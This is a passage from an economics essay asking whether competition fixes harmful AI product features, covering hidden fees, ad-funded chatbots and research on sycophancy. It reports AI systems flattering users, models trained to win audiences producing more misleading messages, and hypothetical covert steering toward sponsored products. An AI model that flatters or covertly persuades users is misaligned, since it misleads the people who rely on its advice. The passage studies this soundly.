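Adding more hotels doesn't help, because the existing ones already make no excess profit. Competition has returned all the parking revenue to guests, but every guest gets the same discount, so naive guests end up paying $16 more than informed ones. The only waste is the $4 that half the guests each spend to avoid the charge.

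In the model, firms set their prices only once. In practice, if every guest learned to take the bus, the first hotel would lose $10 on each and have to raise its room price. Guests would then face honest prices, but the hotel that had educated them would have no advantage over its rivals.

Waste of $2 per guest is arguably a small problem, but the waste may be much larger when the firm hides a harm rather than a charge. Suppose an AI assistant collects data worth $5 a year to its provider, and leaks of that data cost the average user $50. Competition can return the $5 to users through a lower price, but the other $45 is lost.

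### Bad products that survive beside better ones

Sometimes the advertised price can't fall far enough to return all the hidden revenue to customers. For example, a bank that paid people to take its credit card would attract people who took the money and never used the card. A company offering a free chatbot may face the same limit. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka studied markets with such a price floor and a hidden charge that buyers can't avoid in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (2017).

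Let f be the lowest possible advertised price, a the hidden charge, c the cost of the product and v its value to a customer who has no alternative. A firm with market share s prefers to hide the charge if

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − c

The left side is the firm's share of the profit from deception, and the right side is what it could earn by telling everyone the truth and winning the whole market at the highest price informed customers would pay.

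Suppose a product costs $50 to supply and is worth $55 to customers. Firms advertise it at $40 and add a hidden charge of $30, so customers pay $70 and firms make $20 on each sale. With three equal firms, each earns about $6.67 per customer in the market by staying quiet and could earn only $5 by revealing the charge, so they all stay quiet. With ten firms, each earns only $2 by staying quiet, so one of them reveals the charge and the deception ends.

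Competition works here because the product is worth more than it costs. If it were worth only $45, no firm could sell it profitably to informed customers, so no firm would reveal the charge, however many firms competed.

A better product can have the same effect. Informed customers buy the better product at cost, while naive customers buy the inferior one because its advertised price makes it look like a bargain. A firm that told the naive customers the truth would only send them to a product on which no firm makes money, so inferior products can stay profitable because better ones exist.

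A firm that can supply the better product more cheaply than its rivals will tell customers about the deception if its margin on that product exceeds its share of the profit from deceiving them. An AI company with a better assistant and no deceptive business to protect would be well placed to expose its competitors. But if educating customers is expensive, it may educate only a few.

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued more broadly that if people have a weakness that someone can profit from, some firm will exploit it, much as shoppers fill the shortest queue at a supermarket. Critics objected that the book relied heavily on anecdotes, which can't show how often exploitation beats honest competition. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a customer has made a mistake or has unusual tastes.

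### Hidden ticket fees

In January 2014, StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, began showing buyers the full price from the start, including a fee of about 15%. In August 2015 it ran an experiment on several million American visitors, showing a randomly chosen half the fee only at checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, found that these visitors spent about 21% more than the other half and were 14% more likely to buy a ticket. They could have gone back to look for cheaper seats once they saw the fee, but fewer than a quarter did.

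Experience with the site helped customers only a little. Showing fees late still raised spending by about 15% among people who had visited at least ten times. Customers don't seem to have punished StubHub either. Buyers who had seen the fee late were slightly less likely than other buyers to have stopped using the site within a year, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late.

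Customers spent some of the extra money on better seats, so it wasn't all a loss to them. Hiding a fee also doesn't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people began to buy tickets, but more also gave up when they saw the full price, and sales were about the same.

The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub over hidden fees in August 2024, according to Deceptive Design, a website that tracks manipulative design. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in May 2025 requires sellers of live-event tickets to show the full price upfront.

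### Credit cards before and after regulation

Before the US Credit CARD Act of 2009, cardholders with the lowest credit scores paid about 23% of their average balance in fees each year and about 21% in interest. From 2010 the Act required banks to get a customer's consent before charging a fee for exceeding the credit limit, and it capped most late fees at $25.

*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act didn't cover. Over-limit fees on consumer cards fell almost to zero, although banks still let many customers exceed their credit limits. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the limits on fees saved American cardholders $11.9 billion a year. They found no sign that banks recovered the money through higher interest rates, but they couldn't rule out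 a recovery of up to 61%.

If competition had been returning the fees to customers, as in the hotel example, banks would have had to raise other prices when they lost the fees. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that competition was imperfect and that customers had overlooked some of the fees.

The Act also made banks print on each statement how much a customer would save by paying off the debt within three years. These notices saved customers at most about $57 million a year, roughly 0.5% of what the limits on fees saved. The comparison is rough because the notices were about how fast to repay, not about fees, but it suggests that clear information may change behaviour very little.

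Some of these fees may have had an honest purpose. Bar-Gill and Bubb, in *Credit Card Pricing*, describe a rival theory that lenders use them to charge more when a borrower proves riskier than expected. The Act also restricted increases in interest rates. In Nelson's (2025) model of the market, in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, this lowered average prices and benefited customers as a group at every level of credit score. But for more than 30% of the safest subprime (low credit score) borrowers, credit now cost more than they were willing to pay. *Does the Card Act Affect Price Responsiveness?* finds that lenders also became slower to match their rivals' rate changes, especially cuts.

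### Learning, comparison services and honest sellers

Naive customers can learn from experience, which makes hiding a charge less profitable. Suppose a bank's customers face a $20 charge ten times and can avoid it for $4 each time, but half of them are naive at first. If naive customers pay the charge twice before learning to avoid it, hiding it earns the bank an average of $20 per customer, less than the $40 it would earn by revealing the charge and charging $4 each time. If they pay five times before learning, hiding it earns $50, so hiding it is more profitable.

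Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in such fees the longer they have an account. They expect firms to hide each charge at first, and its price to fall as customers learn about it. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

Comparison services can speed up learning, because one investigator can inform millions. Gabaix and Laibson accept this but note that non-profit services may be short of money and commercial ones may give bad advice. For example, personal finance magazines tend to recommend actively picking investments, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazine.

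Investment funds are also one of the best examples of a transparent product winning customers. Actively managed funds try to beat the market and charge more for it, while index funds follow the market at low cost. Vanguard launched the first index fund for ordinary investors in 1976, and by the end of 2023 American index funds held more money than active ones. Customers moved to the cheaper product, but it took nearly fifty years. The investors in Vanguard's funds also own the company, so it had less reason than most companies to protect high fees.

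### What an AI service could hide

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues examined six leading American AI developers and found that all of them used people's conversations to train models by default. This practice resembles the parking charge, since the companies disclose it in their privacy policies and some let users opt out. An easy opt-out doesn't remove the incentive to keep quiet, because in Gabaix and Laibson's formula, a lower cost of avoidance reduces the share of naive customers needed to make hiding profitable.

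Some companies also raise prices after customers have signed up. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled roughly 2.7 million subscribers when it added its AI assistant Copilot to their office software and raised the price. Subscribers could keep the old plan at the old price, but the regulator said they saw that option only if they started to cancel. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds. The regulator's action, rather than a competitor's advertising, made the cheaper plan widely known.

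The evidence on dependence is more limited. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth in 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterward. The study was not a randomized experiment, so something else may have caused the decline. It is conjecture that AI companies might knowingly hide such effects or profit from them.

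Secret steering is also conjecture, unlike the open advertising that some chatbots carry. A company could train an assistant to favour its partners' hotels or insurance slightly whenever the options were close. Each recommendation would look reasonable, and a customer who booked a decent hotel would have no reason to suspect anything. A rival could expose the practice by asking the assistant thousands of similar questions, but would gain little if it had partners of its own.

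## When customer ratings reward the wrong behaviour

Hidden charges and secret steering make money only while customers overlook them, but flattery can stay profitable even when customers notice it, because many of them like it. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It casts doubt on the market objection's second premise, that customers choose what is good for them.

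### Two uses of the same feedback

AI companies use customers' reactions once to train a model and again to decide whether to release it.

In training, the company scores the model's answers with several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

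Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the company's main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If users' ratings make up a share w of the total score, training favours the flattering answer when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w

This happens once w exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Below that level the ratings may do only good, since a thumbs-down often means the answer was wrong. A company could therefore give the ratings more weight, see the model improve, and cross the threshold without noticing.

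Before a release, the company usually runs an A/B test, which compares users' ratings and habits under the new version and the old one. This catches many faults, but it is poor at catching faults that users enjoy. If the company trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings, the model will probably get them in the test too.

A/B tests influence a model much less than training does. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* says that each test gives only a yes or no to one proposed update, and that such tests had probably not shaped models much when it was written. It describes OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, as a sign that this may be changing.

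### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Its engineers changed how the model used memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

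Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the launch for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and the company A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and gave too much praise.

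OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company gave more weight to good figures from users than to the impressions of a few experts.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, and they immediately complained. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It later called the launch a mistake and promised to block releases over such behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

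This is strong evidence for the market objection. Customers complained in public, and the company withdrew a faulty product in less than a week without waiting for a regulator. Few people can have cancelled their subscriptions by then, so the prospect of losing customers, or embarrassment, seems to have been enough to make the company act.

However, customer feedback had also helped cause the fault, and favourable feedback in an A/B test had then supported the launch. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have had different tastes from the people in the test. They also led OpenAI to correct only the most blatant flattery. OpenAI restored a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version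 before.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Cases that journalists collect can't show how common such crises are, or how many of them ChatGPT caused.

In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The chatbot need not be the cause, since loneliness may lead people to use chatbots heavily. But a company that judges its product by daily use would count these people among its most satisfied customers.

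### Customers who missed the flattery

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusional beliefs. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

Many users were furious. *Platformer's Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would return. Some of the anger had little to do with flattery, since people had also lost a tool they used for work without warning.

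In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to employees who saw the message, he told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman said the company had dealt with the serious mental health risks, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. *OpenAI's Model Release Notes* records that in January 2026 the company made the default personality of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational.

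The reporting shows competition working against a safety improvement, because OpenAI saw customers' unenthusiastic response to the safer model as a commercial problem. It doesn't show that OpenAI made its models less honest to meet the target, since a model can be friendly and still tell people that they are wrong.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure is a poor measure of what people wanted, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI also says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Some people may have left the old model because the new ones offered what they had liked about it. The figure is therefore weak evidence that customers tried the flattering model and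 moved on to better ones, though a defender of markets could also point out that OpenAI was willing to disappoint the model's remaining admirers.

### What people choose in experiments

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

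They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

After these live conversations, people who talked to the supportive chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. Some called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "honest", so they evidently had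 not recognized its sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The experiments give this some support, but they compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot. Participants may simply have disliked the disapproval, and some in the live conversations may have been in the right. People may also say they would return to a chatbot without being willing to pay for a subscription.

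In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to briefly discuss a personal problem with three versions of the same model. One agreed with the user, one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. The versions had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

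People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have wanted comfort, which is a good reason to talk to someone. Their choice becomes a problem for the second premise when they act on comforting advice as though it were sound. The other 45.4% chose a version that didn't simply agree with them, so a company could also find customers for a more critical assistant.

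Some users can recognize sycophancy without help. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Some users proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object. Others asked a rival chatbot the same question, or reworded the question to see whether ChatGPT changed its answer to suit them. After detecting sycophancy, some wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and some switched to another company's product.

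These people's behaviour fits the market objection, but not everyone wanted the fault fixed. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. Several users said that ChatGPT's support had helped them through trauma or isolation. The estimates come from counting words. People who discuss chatbots on Reddit also probably know more about them than most users do, and someone who has never suspected flattery has no reason to test for it.

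### Training AI to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train AI to win sales, votes and attention. (Moloch, an ancient god linked with child sacrifice, has become a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

The researchers used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post to match. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people with different life stories, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

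El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that the majority preferred. In their basic method, training minimizes

L = −E[log π(m | a)]

Here a is the source material, m is the winning message together with the reasoning that led to it, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model would write m when given a. E is the average over the training examples. In a second method, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments, which gives it information about why a message won. Both methods reward accuracy only when the audience prefers accurate messages, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

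El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and had GPT-4o look for misrepresentation or disinformation. The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
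| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 23 to about 27. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning over an audience doesn't always require deception.

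Many of the falsehoods were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. A reader who saw only the message could easily miss falsehoods like these.

The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches still increased, by an average of 18%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

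The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. But these people only read the pitches. Nobody received a watch case, found that it wasn't silicone, returned it and warned other buyers, so the experiment leaves out the loss of reputation that Klein and Leffler expected to keep sellers honest. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrications. Such penalties should come sooner for a false claim about a watch case than for a false campaign promise.

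The experiment also provides little evidence about how the number of competitors matters. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained its AI to please audiences could get similar results.

### Whether companies can measure satisfaction later

If immediate ratings reward flattery, companies could ask customers again after the pleasure has worn off. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the April update, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A company that sells subscriptions has good reason to do so. If customers come to regret flattery after two months, a three-month A/B test should favour the more honest model.

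This works only if the company's measurements capture customers' regret. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people had either no AI conversations or 12 sessions about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others and felt increasingly understood by it over time. Its users also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

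The difference is small, and the trial found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others. Three weeks may also be too short for regret to develop. Still, a company that surveyed these users about the chatbot at the end of the trial would have kept the sycophantic version. It would have had to ask about their friends and families to find the possible harm.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a further difficulty, which computer scientists call credit assignment. Suppose a woman has 300 conversations with a chatbot over six months and then says that she regrets leaving her job. The company would have to work out which conversations influenced her, and whether better advice would have led to a better decision. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and refers to a single answer. Because such ratings are plentiful, training tends to rely on them.

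Companies can avoid part of this problem by looking for sycophancy directly. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of its chatbot's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Such monitoring can reveal a fault that customers never complain about, but not how much it affects their lives. To show that long-term feedback works, a company would have to follow customers for months and compare those using a model trained on such feedback with those using an ordinary one. Its managers would also need a reason to accept the result if customers used the better model less.

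Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. It would take account of users' later regret and progress towards their own goals, and it could disagree with them as long as it explained why and let them overrule it. People who already distrust flattery could choose this mode if it were available, but those who mistake flattery for honest advice would have less reason to do so.

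## When users are not the paying customers

If a company's income comes from someone other than its users, it may have little reason to act on their long-term satisfaction, even if it can measure it perfectly. The market objection's third premise is that the people who use an AI also pay for it. This is false for people who use free chatbots and for those whose employer, school or insurer uses AI on them.

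### Why one side pays nothing

In a multi-sided market, a platform serves several groups, such as readers and advertisers, and may charge only some of them. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) gives many examples. Free television channels earn their money from advertisers. Game console makers sell consoles at a loss and collect royalties from game developers. Microsoft did roughly the opposite with Windows, charging users and helping developers.

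In the basic model, each interaction needs one person from each group. With users and advertisers as the two groups, the platform's profit is

(p₁ + p₂ − c) × D₁(p₁) × D₂(p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices that users and advertisers pay per interaction, c is the platform's cost per interaction, and D₁ and D₂ are the shares of users and advertisers willing to take part at those prices.

Suppose that an interaction is worth anything from 0 to 4 cents to a user and from 0 to 10 cents to an advertiser, with all values equally likely, and that it costs the platform 2 cents. The most profitable total price is 6 cents. If the two groups split it equally, 25% of users and 70% of advertisers take part, so 17.5% of possible interactions happen. If advertisers pay all 6 cents, every user and 40% of advertisers take part, so 40% of possible interactions happen. The platform therefore charges users nothing.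 *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2007) notes that in other markets the best price for one group can be below cost or even negative.

A price of zero doesn't by itself mean users are getting a bad deal. In this example, charging users nothing is also the way to split the 6 cents that benefits the two groups most in total. But Rochet and Tirole show that the calculation for maximizing profit generally differs from the one for maximizing welfare. A platform maximizing welfare would count how much each group benefits from the other, while a private one counts only how many people its prices attract or drive away.

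Advertisers could in principle pay users directly for their attention. Rochet and Tirole mention a start-up, CyberGold, that found a way to pay people for viewing online ads to the end. Advertisers worried that people would click through the ads without looking at them, and that those who did so would not be the customers they wanted.

Competition between platforms can favour users. Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, finds that prices depend partly on whether a group joins one platform or all of them. If each person uses only one chatbot, advertisers can reach that person only through the chatbot's owner. The owners therefore compete hard for users and have monopoly power over advertisers. This usually benefits users, at least on price, though Belleflamme and Peitz find exceptions.

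### When a change that hurts users is profitable

Suppose a free chatbot has 100 million users and earns $10 a year per user from advertisers. Its owner makes the answers longer to fit in more ads, which wastes time worth $6 a year to each user. Advertising income rises to $12 per user, and 4% of users leave. Annual revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.152 billion, while the remaining users lose time worth $576 million a year.

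More generally, let r be the revenue per user, g the increase and L the share of users who leave. Revenue rises if

(1 − L)(r + g) > r, or L < g/(r + g)

In the example, the change is profitable if fewer than a sixth of users leave. The formula does not include the harm to those who stay. If each customer instead paid $240 a year for a subscription, the same $2 of advertising income would be worth having only if fewer than 1 in 121 left.

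Ads can also help people. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a chatbot that places ads inside its answers, and in one version writes a user's benefit as

U = θq(1 − δα) + ηqα − T

Here q is the quality of the AI model, θ is how much the user values that quality, α is the amount of advertising, δ is how badly ads disrupt answers, η is how useful the ads are, and T is the subscription price. A user gains from the ads if η > θδ. If η is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, users gain if their θ is below 0.4. Someone looking for a hotel may welcome a sponsored booking link that would only get in the way of someone who needs a careful analysis. The platform can capture the benefit of useful ads by charging more for subscriptions.

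### Advertising compared with subscription

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) examines which way for an online platform to earn money is better for its users. In the paper, the platform offers entertainment and can carry ads for a firm's product, which suits some users and not others. An ad gives each viewer a sometimes mistaken impression of whether the product suits her. Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good, while naive users underestimate how often this happens, perhaps because they don't realize how closely the platform has tailored the ad to them.

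In one of the paper's numerical examples, the product suits half of all users. The ad makes a good impression on 70% of the people it suits and on 30% of the others. A sophisticated user thinks there is a 70% chance that the product suits her after a good impression, and a 30% chance after a bad one. Both impressions are equally common, so her average estimate stays at 50%. Naive users believe that the ad never makes a good impression on people the product doesn't suit. They are certain that it suits them after a good impression and think there is a 23% chance after a bad one, so their average estimate is about 62%.

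Under the model's assumptions about demand, ads therefore increase total sales only to naive users. The firm pays the platform for those extra sales. Naive users also overestimate how much they learn from ads, so they put up with more of them.

If naive users are mistaken enough, the platform chooses advertising over subscription and shows so many ads that sophisticated users stay away. Naive users then buy too much of the advertised product, and their extra demand leads the firm selling it to raise its price. Sophisticated users therefore pay more even though they never see the ads. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. A subscription would leave both groups as well off as they would be without the platform, since it would charge them all that the entertainment is worth to them.

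Adding a paid plan without ads makes the platform more likely to advertise. With only one plan, heavy advertising drives away sophisticated users, and the risk of losing them protects everyone else. A second plan lets the platform sell those users a subscription and show ads to the rest. Similarly, the customers most likely to object to a free chatbot's ads may be the ones who pay to avoid them.

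Competition between platforms may leave users with more of the gains, but it doesn't remove the problem, because naive users are content with a platform that shows them many ads. Acemoglu and Johnson similarly argue in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* that breaking Meta into Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram would not help if all three kept the same business model.

These conclusions depend on users making mistakes that favour advertisers, and the harm is smaller if users gradually learn from disappointing purchases. Acemoglu and colleagues also say the model is less suited to search engines, where people mainly want an answer to a query. This caveat partly applies to chatbots, which people also use for search. In the model, the best outcome for users includes some ads, so advertising is not bad in itself.

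Some evidence suggests that ads only slightly reduce what a service is worth to its users. For nine years, Facebook showed no ads to a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) measured how much 53,166 people would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32, and users who saw ads gave similar answers to those who didn't. The researchers could rule out a median loss from ads of more than 10% of that value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose that four of the seven authors worked for Meta and a fifth did so during the research.

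The experiment is large and randomized, but it can detect only harms that users notice and connect with Facebook. Someone who overpaid for a mattress after seeing a persuasive ad would probably not value Facebook less. If ads raise the mattress's price for everyone, people in the group that sees no ads also pay more, so comparing the groups cannot reveal the increase.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

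OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to some American adults on 9 February 2026. The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on the more expensive plans. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and ads in 89 countries. The great majority of users are on the free plan or Go, according to the Chinese article *ChatGPT Ads Reach a $1 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (Yang, 2026).

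Free users account for a much smaller share of OpenAI's revenue than of its users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that advertising was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, which may have been a temporary peak. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. Even at the higher rate, ads earn only about $2.50 a year per weekly user, while a Go subscription costs $96 a year. OpenAI therefore has much more to lose from annoying its subscribers and business customers. If free users get the same model, subscribers' demands protect them too.

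Before the launch, OpenAI also promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that it would label them and keep them separate from answers, and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. During the test, it would show no ads to people it believed to be under 18, and none near topics such as health or politics. Users of the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

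The company added that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Three months earlier, during its Code Orange, it had set a target for daily users. Having more daily users does not necessarily mean more time per user, but advertisers have reason to want both.

The system's design partly supports the first promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one language model reads the conversation and nominates ads, while a separate system writes the answer. But this separation does not determine how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot check whether the company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product.

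By late March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that ads had not affected the company's measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. One would expect these results if the ads were harmless, but also if they influenced people who didn't notice.

Anthropic's first Super Bowl campaign mocked OpenAI's advertising plans and promised that its own chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads. The market objection predicts that a rival will do this, offering a product without the supposed fault and advertising the difference. ChatGPT nevertheless kept growing, from more than 1 billion weekly users in August to more than 1.2 billion in October, so most users evidently don't mind labelled ads enough to leave.

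### Whether people notice a chatbot's sales pitch

Sponsored recommendations inside an answer are harder to spot than labelled ads below it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books participants named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

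| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

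The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Chatbot users were also more satisfied with the experience than search engine users, so a company that monitored satisfaction would have seen no reason to stop.

The participants may not have lost much. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, though a real advertiser might be selling something worse. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 for the book, people who had faced persuasion kept it about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

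ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are closer to the second row of the table than the third. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had little more effect than the search engine. The rule that keeps ads out of answers therefore matters much more than the labels, and a company under financial pressure would have a lot to gain by relaxing it.

Users who suspect steering can ask the model for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that this short request defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 language models.

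### What a free service has to lose

A defender of markets can fairly reply that advertisers pay only for people's attention, so a free service that drives its users away soon has nothing to sell. Free chatbots may even face more pressure than paid ones in one respect, since trying a rival costs no money. (Habits and stored conversations can still make it hard to leave.)

Some free users may later subscribe. In the earlier example, suppose one user in twenty will eventually pay $240 a year. Each free user is then worth an extra $12 a year on average, and the longer answers become unprofitable once a twelfth of users leave, rather than a sixth.

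This protects users from faults that would make many of them leave, such as slow replies, obvious mistakes or ads that constantly interrupt answers. It does little about the kind of persuasion that Salvi and colleagues tested, because few users will leave over a fault they don't notice. It may do harm when users enjoy the fault, since flattery that keeps them talking gives the company more chances to show ads.

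### AI that one party buys and uses on another

An applicant whose CV an employer screens with AI has less influence than the user of a free chatbot, because the provider earns nothing from her attention and loses nothing if she is unhappy. Market correction therefore depends on what the employer wants and can check.

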